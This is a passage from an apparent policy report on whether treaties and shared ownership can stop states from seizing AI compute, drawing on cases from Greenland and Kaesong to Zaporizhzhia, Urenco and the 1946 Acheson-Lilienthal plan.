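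But other parts of the treaty give an operator some control over the ground around its equipment. A state keeps jurisdiction over the objects it lands. Other states must show due regard for its activities and consult before doing anything that might cause harmful interference. An operator can argue from these duties that others should keep their distance. The argument is quite persuasive for a nuclear reactor, because radiation is dangerous and a nearby lander's engines would blast dust at the equipment.

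In July 2025 Sean Duffy, then the acting head of NASA, directed the agency to have a lunar reactor of at least 100 kilowatts ready for launch by the end of 2029. He noted that China and Russia planned to put a reactor on the Moon by the mid-2030s and warned that the first country to do so could declare a "keep-out zone" that would hinder American plans.

Even a small zone could matter, because states are interested in the same few places near the Moon's south pole, where ridges that get sunlight for most of the year stand close to craters that probably contain ice. A circle with a radius of two kilometres covers only about 12.6 square kilometres of the Moon, which has more surface than Africa, but a handful of such circles could cover the best sites. Whoever held them would control them much like territory without claiming sovereignty, and a state would probably hold a seized data centre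 in the same way.

The Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that the United States and its partners introduced in 2020, try to limit this problem. Signatories may set up safety zones but should keep them to a reasonable size, notify others and end them when the operation ends. China and Russia have not signed.

The treaty requires parties to open their stations and vehicles on the Moon to representatives of other parties, on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable notice. In practice, only a state that can land people or robots nearby could use this right, and none ever has. No state has appropriated any part of the Moon, but none has yet had much to gain by doing so. The absence of violations since 1967 is therefore weak evidence that the treaty will hold once the best sites become useful.

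### Greenland

Greenland is a self-governing territory within the Kingdom of Denmark. The United States has had military rights there since 1941, and a broader agreement of April 1951 remains the basis for its presence. *The Defence of Greenland*, in the journal *Polar Record*, reprints the agreement.

Under the agreement, the United States may build what it likes, station troops, and control ships and aircraft in any "defence area" that the two governments agree it should run, all without paying Denmark. It has exclusive jurisdiction there over everyone except Danish nationals. These rights last as long as the North Atlantic Treaty does. In return, the American rights are "without prejudice" to Danish sovereignty, both flags fly over the bases, and Danish officials may move freely everywhere in Greenland. Disagreements about interpretation go to the Danish foreign minister and the American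 ambassador, and the agreement sets no penalty for breaking its terms.

Danish access did not always provide real oversight. Denmark publicly barred nuclear weapons from its territory, but in January 1968 an American bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the base at Thule. A Danish prime minister had privately indicated in 1957 that he would not object to nuclear weapons in Greenland, which became public in the 1990s.

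The United States later used much less of its access than it could have. *Greenland* (2026), from the special operations site SOF News, cites estimates of up to 17,000 American personnel at seventeen sites during the Cold War, compared with about 150 in 2026. Washington could have sought more bases under the existing agreement. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Danish officials were therefore baffled when President Trump pressed for ownership and his press secretary said that using the military was "always an option". Trump also announced extra tariffs on eight European countries that opposed him, according to Outlook India's *Denmark Rejects Trump's Claim US Has Secured Greenland, Says Island Remains Danish*. French President Macron suggested possible retaliatory tariffs, and the European Union discussed other economic measures.

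Owning Greenland would have given the United States control of its minerals and foreign relations, without the need for Danish consent. Trump may also have wanted to be seen acquiring the island, a motive Altman and Lee consider common in small land grabs.

The dispute then turned into a negotiation over access. After meeting NATO's secretary general in Davos in January, Trump said a new deal would bring "total access" with no time limit, according to Baird Maritime's *Trump touts "total access" Greenland deal*. A 2004 amendment had required the United States to consult and inform Denmark and Greenland before making significant changes to its operations. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks Carte Blanche for Military Presence in Greenland* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that Washington wanted to remove any limits on its military presence. Another possibility was to turn bases into sovereign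 American territory. Chatham House's *If Trump's 'framework' Greenland agreement relies on creating 'sovereign' bases* (2026) warned that this would cause lasting legal problems, partly because lawyers could dispute whether Greenlanders' right to self-determination protects the island's unity.

Trump and the prime ministers of Denmark and Greenland signed a new agreement in New York on 22 September 2026. The preamble to the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark* reaffirms the kingdom's sovereignty and territorial integrity and recognises Greenlanders as a people with a right to self-determination. Under the agreement, the United States may expand its base at Pituffik (formerly Thule) and open defence areas at Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig.

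The agreement also says the United States "may establish" further defence areas, but the parties must agree on the details. If they can't do so within 90 days, the matter goes to deputy ministers and then to ministers. Article IV provides no further step, so the two sides could still dispute whether Denmark can refuse a base or only negotiate its terms.

Denmark made other concessions. *Trump secures Greenland military deal* (Percival, 2026) reports that the agreement has no expiry date and gives Washington a say over sensitive foreign investment. States outside NATO may not set up military facilities in Greenland without the consent of all three governments. If Greenland becomes independent, it must remain in NATO and take on the existing defence obligations.

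Greenland's parliament approved the security agreement with the US and Denmark in November without opposition, and Denmark's followed on 19 November by 109 votes to none, as CBS News' *Greenland security deal with U.S. and Denmark OK'd by Danish lawmakers* reported. The agreement takes effect once Denmark and Greenland confirm in a diplomatic note that their parliaments have completed the necessary steps. It does not need a US Senate vote because it is not technically a treaty.

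The signatories still describe the agreement differently. On 26 November Trump told reporters "we got Greenland". Danish officials called this inaccurate, and one pointed out that the agreement places Greenland within the Kingdom of Denmark (Percival, 2026, *Denmark hits back at Trump over "we got Greenland" claim*).

The 1951 agreement did not stop the United States from threatening to take Greenland. It may have made a settlement easier, because negotiators could amend a text that already protected Danish sovereignty and give Trump something to announce. European counter-threats and the risk of breaking up NATO may have mattered just as much. The United States still gained rights after threatening an ally, and other strong states may conclude that a signed agreement is a starting point for further demands.

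### Which feature made the difference?

The four cases chosen here can't prove a rule, though they can help rule out simple explanations. They are well known because each went strikingly well or badly, or looks about to be tested, so a random sample of agreements might look different. Even if each of the four features below were simply present or absent, they could combine in sixteen ways, and four cases can show at most four of those.

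| | Antarctica | Ukraine | The Moon | Greenland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the prize | Low so far | High | Low so far, rising at a few sites | High, but much of it already available |
| Inspection | Anywhere, at any time | None of Russia's conduct | Allowed, never used | Danish officials may move freely |
| Access without seizure | Yes, for science | Yes, a leased naval base | Yes, outside any keep-out zones | Yes, for military use |
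| Outsiders with a duty to enforce | None | None | None | NATO allies, though the threat came from the strongest of them |
| Result | Held since 1961 | Broken in 2014 and 2022 | No seizure yet | No seizure, terms revised under threat |

The Antarctic Treaty has held without an enforcer, so treaties do not seem to need one, though they might where the territory or resources are valuable. The clearest failure is Ukraine, where nobody had a duty to act if the agreement was broken. Greenland shows that an alliance offers much less protection against its own leading member.

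Inspection may help explain why the Antarctic Treaty has held, but it would not have stopped Russia from seizing Crimea. It helps most when the parties fear secret preparations, whereas a state that seizes something openly has already accepted that everyone will know.

Guaranteed access reduces the gain from seizure only if seizure would end that access. Russian troops occupied the naval base that Ukraine leased to Russia in Crimea, so Ukraine could not cut off Russia's access when Russia seized the rest of the peninsula. The lease also meant that troops were already in place for the seizure. An owner who rents out compute remotely can still cut off a government customer, but one who lets the government install its own staff and equipment in the building is closer to Ukraine's position.

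The explanation that best fits these results is that treaties hold when what they protect has little value. The rule that has lasted longest under regular inspection covers a place that few states wanted to exploit, while the one that failed outright covered something its violator badly wanted. This is discouraging for agreements to protect compute, which is valuable now.

The Thule Island case suggests that an agreement can itself reduce the value of what a state seizes. Article IV could do this because title to land exists only if other states accept it, and they can agree in advance not to. Captured chips work whether or not other states accept the seizure, so an agreement on compute would need a practical way to make them less useful, as well as a legal rule against seizing them.

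## Can joint administration stop the stronger partner from taking over?

States can make seizure harder by ensuring that none of them has a site to itself. Under joint administration, the partners can share four powers. Ownership gives a partner a right to the assets and what they produce. Votes give it a say in how the site operates. Staffing lets its own people run the equipment. Physical custody gives it control of the land, the gates and the guards.

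A partner can hold some of these powers without the others. An industrial park in North Korea, two uranium enrichment companies in western Europe and a nuclear power station in Ukraine show how much each power helps its holder when relations break down.

### Kaesong

The Kaesong Industrial Complex lies just north of the border between the two Koreas. It opened in 2004 and combined South Korean capital and technology with North Korean labour, as VOA's *10 Years after shutdown, North Korea shows signs of using former joint* recounts. By early 2016, more than 120 South Korean companies employed about 54,000 North Koreans there. The companies owned the factories and machines, South Korean managers ran them, and electricity came over a line from the South, but North Korea had custody of the site.

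In 2000 the two governments agreed not to expropriate each other's investors without compensation and to have arbitrators settle disputes, but the arbitration body never heard a case. In April 2013 North Korea withdrew its workers during a political crisis, and production stopped for about five months. To reopen the complex, both governments promised that August to keep it running whatever the political situation, and they set up a joint committee to oversee it.

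South Korea broke that promise on 10 February 2016, when it suspended all operations at Kaesong after a North Korean nuclear test and rocket launch. It said that wages from the complex were paying for weapons, though a panel appointed by the next South Korean government found no firm evidence for this. On 11 February North Korea gave the remaining South Koreans a few hours to leave, froze the companies' assets and declared the complex a military zone. South Korea cut off the electricity that night.

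North Korea was much poorer than South Korea, but it kept the factories because they were on its territory. The "stronger partner" at a shared site may therefore be whichever state controls physical access to it.

North Korea lost more than $100 million a year in wages, but it has since made some use of the factories and land it kept. In satellite images from 28 September 2026, VOA counted eleven buses at former South Korean factory sites and identified a new building, apparently finished in 2024, on a plot that a South Korean food company had used. The buses suggest people work there, but they don't show what the factories make or how much.

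South Korea has had little success getting compensation. Kim (2026), in *North Korea ordered to pay $32 million for destroying inter-Korean office*, reports that a Seoul court awarded the South Korean government 44.6 billion won in September for a joint liaison office in Kaesong that North Korea blew up in 2020. This was the first time the government had sued North Korea directly, and the government has no obvious way to collect the money.

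The 2013 promise also shows that guaranteeing a shared site will stay open can mean giving up leverage. South Korea's main leverage was its ability to withhold electricity, managers and orders, which it had promised not to use. In February 2026 its Unification Ministry called the suspension of the joint industrial park "self-inflicted" (Kim, 2026, *Seoul laments 'self-inflicted' closure of joint industrial park with North Korea*). An AI company that promised a host state uninterrupted service, even in a crisis, would give up the same kind of leverage.

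### Eurodif

Eurodif was a French-led company that enriched uranium, raising the proportion of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction until the uranium could fuel a reactor. France, Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden founded it in 1973, and Iran bought in after Sweden withdrew. Iran owned about 10% through a holding company it shared with France, and had a right to the same share of the output. It also lent $1 billion towards the plant at Tricastin in southern France. French staff ran the plant, using French technology that the other shareholders never received.

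After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled much of the Shah's nuclear programme and stopped its payments. When Iran later asked for enriched uranium, France refused. The two governments argued about the loan until 1991. By then, France had agreed to repay a total of about $1.6 billion. Iran remained an indirect shareholder but never received any enriched uranium.

Iran's shares in Eurodif gave it a claim to money but no way to obtain the enriched uranium. France didn't have to seize anything, because the plant was already on its territory and it could refuse to deliver. Iranian officials have cited Eurodif as proof that their country needs its own enrichment plants. It is not clear proof, because Iran stopped paying first and had no working power station that needed the fuel.

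A country that bought a minority share in an AI project on American soil would be in a similar position. The US government could let it keep its shares but cut off its access to the model, much as it did to foreign users of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Partners who expect this may decide to build their own data centres, as Iran developed its own enrichment, and then the joint project would not have prevented a race.

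### Zaporizhzhia

Ukraine alone owned and ran the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, the largest in Europe, until Russian troops captured it in March 2022. Governments began to discuss joint operation only afterwards, so the case is evidence about whether sharing control can undo a seizure, which is harder than preventing one.

Russia first took physical control of the plant and then took over its staffing. The plant's Ukrainian operator, Energoatom (2026), says about 11,000 people worked there before the occupation. Workers who refused to sign contracts with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, lost their passes, and in February 2024 the occupiers barred the last Energoatom staff from the site. Energoatom calls these employees the plant's most valuable asset and says that Russia failed to seize them.

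The plant has generated no electricity since September 2022, but it is hard to say how much of that is due to missing staff. Polityuk's December 2025 Reuters report describes other obstacles. The destruction of the Kakhovka dam in 2023 drained the reservoir that supplied cooling water, and Ukrainian officials think the remaining water could cool one reactor, or two at most. Four reactors use American-designed fuel. Energoatom's head also says that Russia lacks some of the equipment and spare parts it needs. Rosatom "categorically rejects" this, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Russia weighs grid link for ZNPP*. Rosatom points out that it runs reactors of the same type in Russia.

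Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have been at the plant since September 2022 (IAEA, *Update 258*, 2024). They report on its safety, and the agency has negotiated local ceasefires so that crews could repair power lines. This work is valuable because the reactors and spent fuel need cooling even when the plant is idle. But the inspectors can't make Russia leave. The IAEA's governing bodies have repeatedly called on Russia to return the plant, and Energoatom says the occupiers severely restrict the inspectors' access to important areas.

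An international body also has to work with the state that holds the site. In November 2026 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, defended his choice of a senior Russian nuclear regulator as his deputy, according to the Kyiv Independent's *'Normal staffing issue'*. Ukraine had sanctioned the official for his part in extending Russian regulation to Zaporizhzhia. Grossi replied that international civil servants are independent and that another Russian had held the post before. He may be right about this appointment, but a body that ran a shared data centre would face similar suspicions whenever its members quarrelled.

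The United States has proposed several ways to share the plant. An American peace plan in late 2025 reportedly had the IAEA supervise a restart and gave Russia and Ukraine half the electricity each. A later version gave the United States, Ukraine and Russia a third each, with the Americans as chief manager, according to Ukrinform's *Zelensky*. President Zelensky countered with a venture between Ukraine and the United States only, in which the Americans could decide how to use their half of the power. He presumed they would pass it to Russia, according to Michigan Public's *U.S. and Ukraine reach consensus on key issues* (2025).

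Zelensky objected to more than the ownership split. In *US proposed dividing ZNPP "into three." This is unfair*, he asks how Ukrainian specialists would get into a plant that was still militarised and where they would live, and owning a third of the shares would not solve either problem.

Russia's position shows that it cares most about operating the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. Rosatom's head, Alexei Likhachev, said he would consider an international arrangement for selling and using the electricity, but that Rosatom would "of course" operate the plant, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Russia discuss Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant situation*. This would leave Rosatom with custody of the plant and control of its staffing. In TASS's *Rosatom CEO says Kiev's claims to ZNPP under Trump peace plan*, he says any agreement will follow "the reality on the ground", meaning Russian military control.

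By the end of November 2026, Russia and Ukraine had not agreed to run the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant jointly. UNN's *The issue of the de-occupation of the ZNPP was raised* reports that Kyrylo Budanov, who heads Zelensky's office, said peace talks had covered the plant, but that their positions on territory were still "diametrically opposed", despite some shifts. He treated the plant as a detail of that larger dispute. On 25 November the plant lost its only working power line and switched to diesel generators, for the 28th time in the war. Russia proposed a ceasefire from 5 December to repair the line, according to UNIAN's *Russia has proposed a local ceasefire around the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant*.

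### Urenco

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany created the legal basis for Urenco, another uranium enrichment company, in the Treaty of Almelo of 1970. British, Dutch and German shareholders each own a third. A committee of the three governments supervises the company and decides unanimously on sensitive matters, such as sharing Urenco's technology with another country. Each of the three countries has a plant, and Urenco opened a fourth in New Mexico in 2010.

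Urenco enriches uranium in centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at very high speed. A company it owns jointly with the French firm Orano makes the centrifuges and supplies them to plants in France and the United States as sealed units, or "black boxes". Staff at these plants can run the centrifuges, but they don't receive the designs or learn how to make more.

In more than fifty years, none of the three countries has tried to take over the plant on its soil. The governments have settled their disagreements by negotiation, including one in the late 1970s over a contract to supply Brazil. But they were allies, and each could buy all the enriched uranium it needed. A country that seized its own plant would also have lost its share in the others. Urenco therefore shows that shared votes can work among friendly states, but nobody has tested the arrangement between rivals.

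The company's worst failure was a theft by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch subcontractor in the early 1970s. He took home centrifuge designs and lists of suppliers, which Pakistan used to build its own enrichment plant and eventually nuclear weapons. Bringing in staff from every partner country makes it harder to hide what a site is doing, but it also gives more people the chance to steal from it.

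Sealing a machine stops its operator from copying it but not from running it. The same is true of a captured AI chip. Model weights are more like Khan's drawings, because a copy works as well as the original.

### Custody and supplies

| | Kaesong | Eurodif | Zaporizhzhia | Urenco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | South Korean companies owned the factories | Mostly French, about 10% Iranian | Ukrainian, though Russia claims it | One third for each country |
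| Votes | Joint committee | French majority | Never shared | Three governments, unanimously |
| Staffing | South Korean managers, North Korean workers | French | Ukrainian, until Russia replaced them | Mostly local at each plant |
| Physical custody | North Korea | France | Russia, since March 2022 | Each host has its own plant |
| Who kept the site | North Korea | France | Russia, so far | Nobody tried to take over |

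In all three disputes, the state with physical custody kept the site. Shares and votes didn't change that, although Iran's loan did give it a claim that France eventually paid. Three well-known cases can't show how often custody decides the outcome. But they include a rich democracy, a poor dictatorship and an invading army, so the result is less likely to depend on the type of government.

Sites that depended on staff and supplies from outside were worth less to whoever kept them. North Korea lost the electricity and customers for the site it kept, and Russia has held Europe's largest nuclear plant for more than four years without selling any power from it. Delays like these would hurt a seized data centre much more than they hurt these sites. If the world's compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, a data centre that stood idle for four years would have about a fortieth of its original share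 of that compute.

But a data centre would probably be easier to restart than a nuclear plant, because it needs far fewer people and doesn't need a reservoir or a nuclear regulator. The partners could try to recreate South Korea's leverage by drawing the site's power from across a border or by leaving essential maintenance to foreign engineers. However, the host would then depend on that foreign power or those engineers in ordinary times too.

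### Who would run a joint AI project?

Several writers have proposed that states develop advanced AI together. The simplest argument is that they could share the cost. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) estimated that the largest training run possible by 2030 could need tens of millions of H100-equivalents, 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars. Few companies or governments could pay for that alone. A joint project could also reduce the pressure to race, because the partners would see each other's progress and share the results.

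Joint projects could make seizure less attractive too, since a partner that took over one site would risk losing its access to the others.

Most proposals borrow from existing organisations. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, described a "CERN for AI" in 2024, named after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. In 2025 researchers at Forethought, a research group in Oxford, suggested following the model of Intelsat, the organisation through which the United States and other countries built a global network of communications satellites from 1964. Europe also shares compute on a small scale through LUMI, a supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, that a European public body owns and about ten countries helped pay for.

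| | CERN | Intelsat in 1964 | LUMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes | Each member state has one vote | Weighted votes, with 61% for the United States | The EU and participating states |
| Who staffs it | Its own international staff | Comsat, an American company, managed the system | CSC, a Finnish state-owned company |
| Who hosts it | Switzerland and France | The United States for central control; other countries had their own ground stations | Finland |
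| Who guards it | Its own security staff, with host police outside | Nobody could easily reach the satellites | Finnish staff and police |

CERN is probably the least suitable model for a site that a state might want to seize. Its members publish their results, and the laboratory does no military work, so Switzerland would gain little by occupying it. An agreement bars Swiss officials from entering without the director-general's consent, but the police could still enter if their government decided to break it.

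Intelsat is closer to what a powerful state might accept. The United States supplied most of the money and technology and had enough votes to block any decision. But on important matters it needed the support of partners with at least another 12.5% of the votes, so the other members could block a decision if more than about two-thirds of their votes went against it. Later rules capped any one member's vote at 40%. These limits protected the smaller members in committee votes, but would have done little if the US government had told Comsat, an American company, to ignore the committee.

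Belfield proposes a partnership between governments and companies, led by the United States and its allies. It would begin with a pilot, grow as its results justified more investment, absorb the remaining projects and then seek agreements with adversaries. Members would join partly for access to scarce chips. Belfield argues that such a project would be more legitimate, more secure and less adversarial than one run by a technology company or a single state. Involving several governments would certainly make it harder to misuse the project secretly. But if the main facilities were in the United States, the allies would depend on American restraint, as Iran depended on French restraint.

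The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023, goes much further. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most things people can. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, while its members banned such work everywhere else and shared the benefits. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis set aside whether governments would agree to this. If they did, the world's only lawful advanced AI laboratory would be within reach of the host state's police.

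Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, reject joint development for now because they think nobody knows how to make superhuman AI safe. They instead propose a halt under the shared control of an Executive Council, which at first would consist only of the United States and China. No one could keep more than about 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Any AI agreement depends on these two countries taking part, so a council they control is more credible than one that gives every state an equal vote. But each country would keep custody of the facilities on its own soil. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that detecting secret violations doesn't prevent open ones, for which they rely on sanctions and, if necessary, stronger measures.

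### A larger prize

The main objection to all these projects is that gathering compute in one place gives a state more to seize. How much more depends on where the compute is located and who is entitled to use it. Suppose five states pool compute worth 100, and each is entitled to 20. If a host seizes the compute on its soil and loses access to the rest, it gains the value of what it hosts minus the 20 it was already entitled to.

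| Where the compute stands | Host's gain from seizing it |
|---|---|
| All 100 in one country | 80 |
| 40 in one country, 15 in each of the others | 20 for the largest host |
| 20 in each country | 0 |

If the partners divide the sites in proportion to their entitlements, a partner that seizes the sites it hosts gains nothing directly, even without a penalty. This may be part of why Urenco has been stable. The 1946 plan for an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would have owned the most dangerous nuclear plants, also relied on spreading them among states.

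About 72% of the world's compute is in the United States. If all the world's compute were pooled where it stands and the United States accepted the 61% share it had in Intelsat, it would still gain 11% of the total by taking over the sites on its soil. To remove that gain, the partners would have to give the United States a larger share, which other countries would resent, or build more data centres elsewhere, which the American government would probably resist.

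The arithmetic also leaves out model weights. If every site has a complete copy of the best model, a host that seizes even a small site gets the whole model. The partners could keep part of the model at each site, or require several partners' keys to unlock it, so that no site was useful alone. But any partner could then stop the project by withdrawing, as South Korea did at Kaesong, and one that only wanted to hold the others back could easily do so.

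Spreading the sites may not be enough if a single large training run has to happen in one place. In that case, the partners could guard the site jointly. A force with soldiers from several countries would be a better tripwire than inspectors, but it would still depend on the host for food and water, and probably for electricity. The United States and China also seem very unlikely to accept foreign troops around their most important data centres. Without those troops, the host would have sole custody of the most valuable site.

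## How did the 1946 plan for atomic energy deal with seizure?

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs and the plants to make them, and its experts expected that lead to disappear within five to twenty years. The United Nations had just set up an Atomic Energy Commission to look for ways of controlling the technology. To decide what the United States should propose, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson turned to five consultants, including their chairman, David Lilienthal, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. In March the government released their work as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer, Thomas and colleagues, 1946). The consultants wanted an international body to own the world's most dangerous nuclear plants, so they had to consider what would happen if a country seized the ones on its soil.

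### Why ownership instead of inspection

The consultants rejected a simpler plan in which each country would run its own plants and inspectors would check that it made no bombs. They objected that a reactor that generates power can also make plutonium, so inspectors would have to guess what its owner intended. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, describes some of the consultants' other reasons. They doubted that good scientists would want to work as policemen, and thought Americans would resent a large force of foreign inspectors as much as anyone else would.

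*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium. The Authority would do all the mining and run the refineries, the plants that separate explosive uranium, and the large reactors that make plutonium. It would also research atomic explosives, so that it would be the first to learn of any new danger. Governments and companies could still run small research reactors and eventually power stations, using fuel leased from the Authority.

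Giving the Authority the sole right to carry out dangerous activities, such as mining uranium, would make violations easier to recognise. Anyone else's uranium mine would be a violation, whatever its owner planned to do with the ore. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* treats interference with one of the Authority's plants as the clearest danger sign.

### What the plan offered in place of guards

The consultants did not think the Authority could defend a plant against the country it was in. A United Nations guard might be desirable but would be "little more than a token". They relied on four other things to make seizure less useful.

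The plan's first measure against seizure was to spread plants and stockpiles among countries. The Authority's charter would require a strategic balance, so that no country gained a decisive advantage by seizing those on its soil. If one country seized its plants, the others would have similar ones within their own borders. This would also protect them if the Authority or the United Nations collapsed. The most dangerous plants would therefore be assigned to countries on security grounds, though each host could choose the site and use the electricity. In 1947 the majority on the UN commission adopted the same principle. According to Wu, they wanted the treaty to settle the distribution because they thought it too important to leave to the international agency.

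The Authority would also keep its stocks small and, where possible, "denatured". This meant mixing in another isotope of the same element, so that the material could still fuel a reactor but would not readily explode. The consultants admitted that a state could remove the added isotope, but thought this would require complex plants and skilled engineers. They were too optimistic about denaturing, which Wu found nobody had demonstrated in practice 25 years later.

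The plan's third protection was that seizure would be unmistakable. Soldiers entering an international plant would alarm other governments and their voters in a way that a discrepancy in an inspector's accounts might not.

Finally, the other countries would have time to respond. The consultants estimated that a seizer would need "a year or more" to make enough weapons to affect the outcome of a war. Wu quotes one group member's scenario, in which the ruler of fictional Ruritania sends soldiers to expel the Authority's staff and starts removing the denaturant, but needs about a year to make a bomb. The other member countries go to war with conventional weapons, and their aircraft attack the plant first. The plan still depended on other countries being willing to fight, but it gave them a chance to do so before the seizer had atomic weapons.

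### Twenty against eighty

To illustrate what strategic balance can do, suppose five states host the Authority's 100 units of plant and stockpile. One state seizes everything on its soil, and the other four respond by taking over what they host.

| | Seizer holds | The other four hold |
|---|---|---|
| 20 units in each state | 20 | 80 |
| The same, but the seizer has 30 more hidden | 50 | 80 |
| The same, but the seizer has 70 more hidden | 90 | 80 |
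| 75 units in the seizer's country, 25 in the others | 75 | 25 |
| The same, but the seizer has 30 more hidden | 105 | 25 |

If 100 units are spread equally among five countries, a country that seizes the units on its territory has a quarter as many as the other four combined. If 75 of the units are in one country, that country can seize them and have three times as many as the others combined.

The other four states' 80 units outweigh the seizer's 20 only if those states act together, since each one alone has the same amount as the seizer. If one of the four joins the seizer, their side has 40 units against 60, and if two join, it has 60 against 40. Anyone planning the distribution would have to consider alliances as well as the number of countries.

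If all five states hold equal shares, one of them needs more than 60 hidden units to overtake the other four combined. But a much smaller hidden stock could be decisive if it consisted of finished bombs, which the seizer could use at once. It would be the only country with atomic weapons for the year or more that the others would need to make their own from their 80 units.

The consultants thought that a secret programme large enough to be a threat would be impossible to hide, because it would have to include every step from the mine to the bomb. That reasoning doesn't cover bombs or explosive material that a state made before the agreement and didn't declare, and in 1946 the United States was the only country with bombs. Controlling the mines would also have been harder than the consultants expected, because prospectors later found uranium in unexpected places. The first Soviet test in August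 1949 surprised most American intelligence analysts, but the Authority never existed, so this doesn't show that its staff would have missed the preparations.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan. Baruch thought the consultants had designed little more than a warning device. Lilienthal agreed that it was a warning device, but he and Acheson argued that absolute security was impossible. Baruch also thought the warning might come as little as three months before the seizer had weapons, and that new technology could shorten that time. Wu could not establish where Baruch got the three-month figure.

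With so little time, Baruch wanted to settle the punishment in advance. The proposal he presented on 14 June 1946 would have made it an offence to seize the Authority's property, interfere with its work or possess a bomb illegally. The UN Security Council would decide how to respond, but its five permanent members could not use their veto to protect a violator. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates warmly approved of the speech but many privately criticised the veto clause as "unrealistic".

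Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the veto strategically irrelevant. They cite Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, who pointed out that if one country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond, even by declaring war. A veto can't physically stop a country from fighting, but it could affect whether the fighting was legal. A state that seizes a plant on its own soil has not attacked anyone, so others might struggle to justify bombing the plant as self-defence. American negotiators noticed this problem and, Wu reports, suggested that the treaty could define "armed attack" to include some of the steps leading up to one. That might have achieved much of what Baruch wanted without a dispute over the veto.

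Baruch also gave way to mining companies and left more mining and refining in national or private hands. This weakened the original plan's warning system, because a mine that the Authority did not run would no longer be a violation in itself.

### What the Soviet Union objected to

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, offered a rival plan on 19 June. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and each would punish violations under its own laws. He insisted on keeping the veto and called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", because it would let outsiders interfere in a country's internal affairs. The Soviet Union later accepted periodic inspections of declared plants, but not inspectors living permanently on its territory.

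The Soviet Union also expected the United States to dominate the Authority. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, thought any such organisation would probably be American in practice. Spreading the plants equally among states would not have looked balanced to a country with few allies. If four of the five hosts in the example were friendly to Washington, Moscow would see 80 units on the American side and 20 on its own, even before any seizure.

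Better terms might not have helped much. *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily consider an agreement possible or desirable. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians think Stalin was unlikely to accept any form of international control. In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. The talks continued until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

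### Getting from a monopoly to a balance

The strategic balance would exist only once the Authority was fully running. At the start, every plant that could make a bomb was in the United States, and most would stay there for years, so other countries would be at a disadvantage throughout the transition. The consultants presented the American lead to Americans as a benefit of the plan. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* says that if the plan collapsed during the transition, the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons".

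The order of the steps made this worse. The Authority would first survey and control raw materials, which meant sending foreign geologists into the Soviet Union. The United States would hand over its plants and bombs later, on a schedule still to be negotiated. The plan set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. Wallace compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union had only two cards, its secret research and its unknown uranium reserves. He said the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

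The United States had its own reasons to go slowly. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home while the Soviet Union had kept a large army. If the Americans gave up the bomb in one step, the Soviet Union would be the stronger military power. This was again a commitment problem, because each side wanted the other to take the first irreversible step and neither could guarantee that it would do its own part afterwards.

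The consultants argued that the schedule might determine whether countries accepted the plan, but would not affect how well it worked once in operation. They were probably right, but the plan could not protect anyone if the parties never reached that stage.

The example shows how much the leading state might have to concede. If it has 75 of the 100 units, it can move 55 of them abroad to equalize the shares. Or it can keep all 75 and stop building until the other four have built another 275, which would give each of the five 75.

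### The lessons Zaidi and Dafoe draw

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan faced so many obstacles that better policymaking would probably not have saved it. Any schedule for carrying it out favoured one side at some stage. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to bomb. An agreement would have been more likely if the two countries had been roughly equal in both conventional and atomic forces, because they could then have made matching concessions.

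Zaidi and Dafoe also think the consultants were wrong to rely so heavily on denaturing, which other scientists criticised as soon as the plan became public. Any proposal for AI that depends on an untested technical safeguard could have the same weakness. Still, they are struck that influential people in the only country with the bomb seriously considered giving it up. This suggests that a frightening new technology can lead governments to consider proposals they would normally dismiss.

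They warn against reading too much into one episode, especially because historians know less about Soviet decisions than American ones. AI also differs from early nuclear technology in that companies lead its development, it has uses throughout the economy, and it is harder to verify what others are doing with it.

Another difference makes strategic balance more promising for AI. More nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, so a seizer with 20 units might have built all the bombs it needed to deter countries with 80. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI capability stops being useful. If they are right, a country with a quarter of its rivals' compute would remain at a serious disadvantage.

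### Which conditions does compute meet?

The argument of 1946 needs several things to be true at once. Compute currently meets only some of them.

| Condition | Does compute meet it? |
|---|---|
| The assets are spread so that the others can outweigh any seizer | No, because nearly three-quarters of compute is in the United States |
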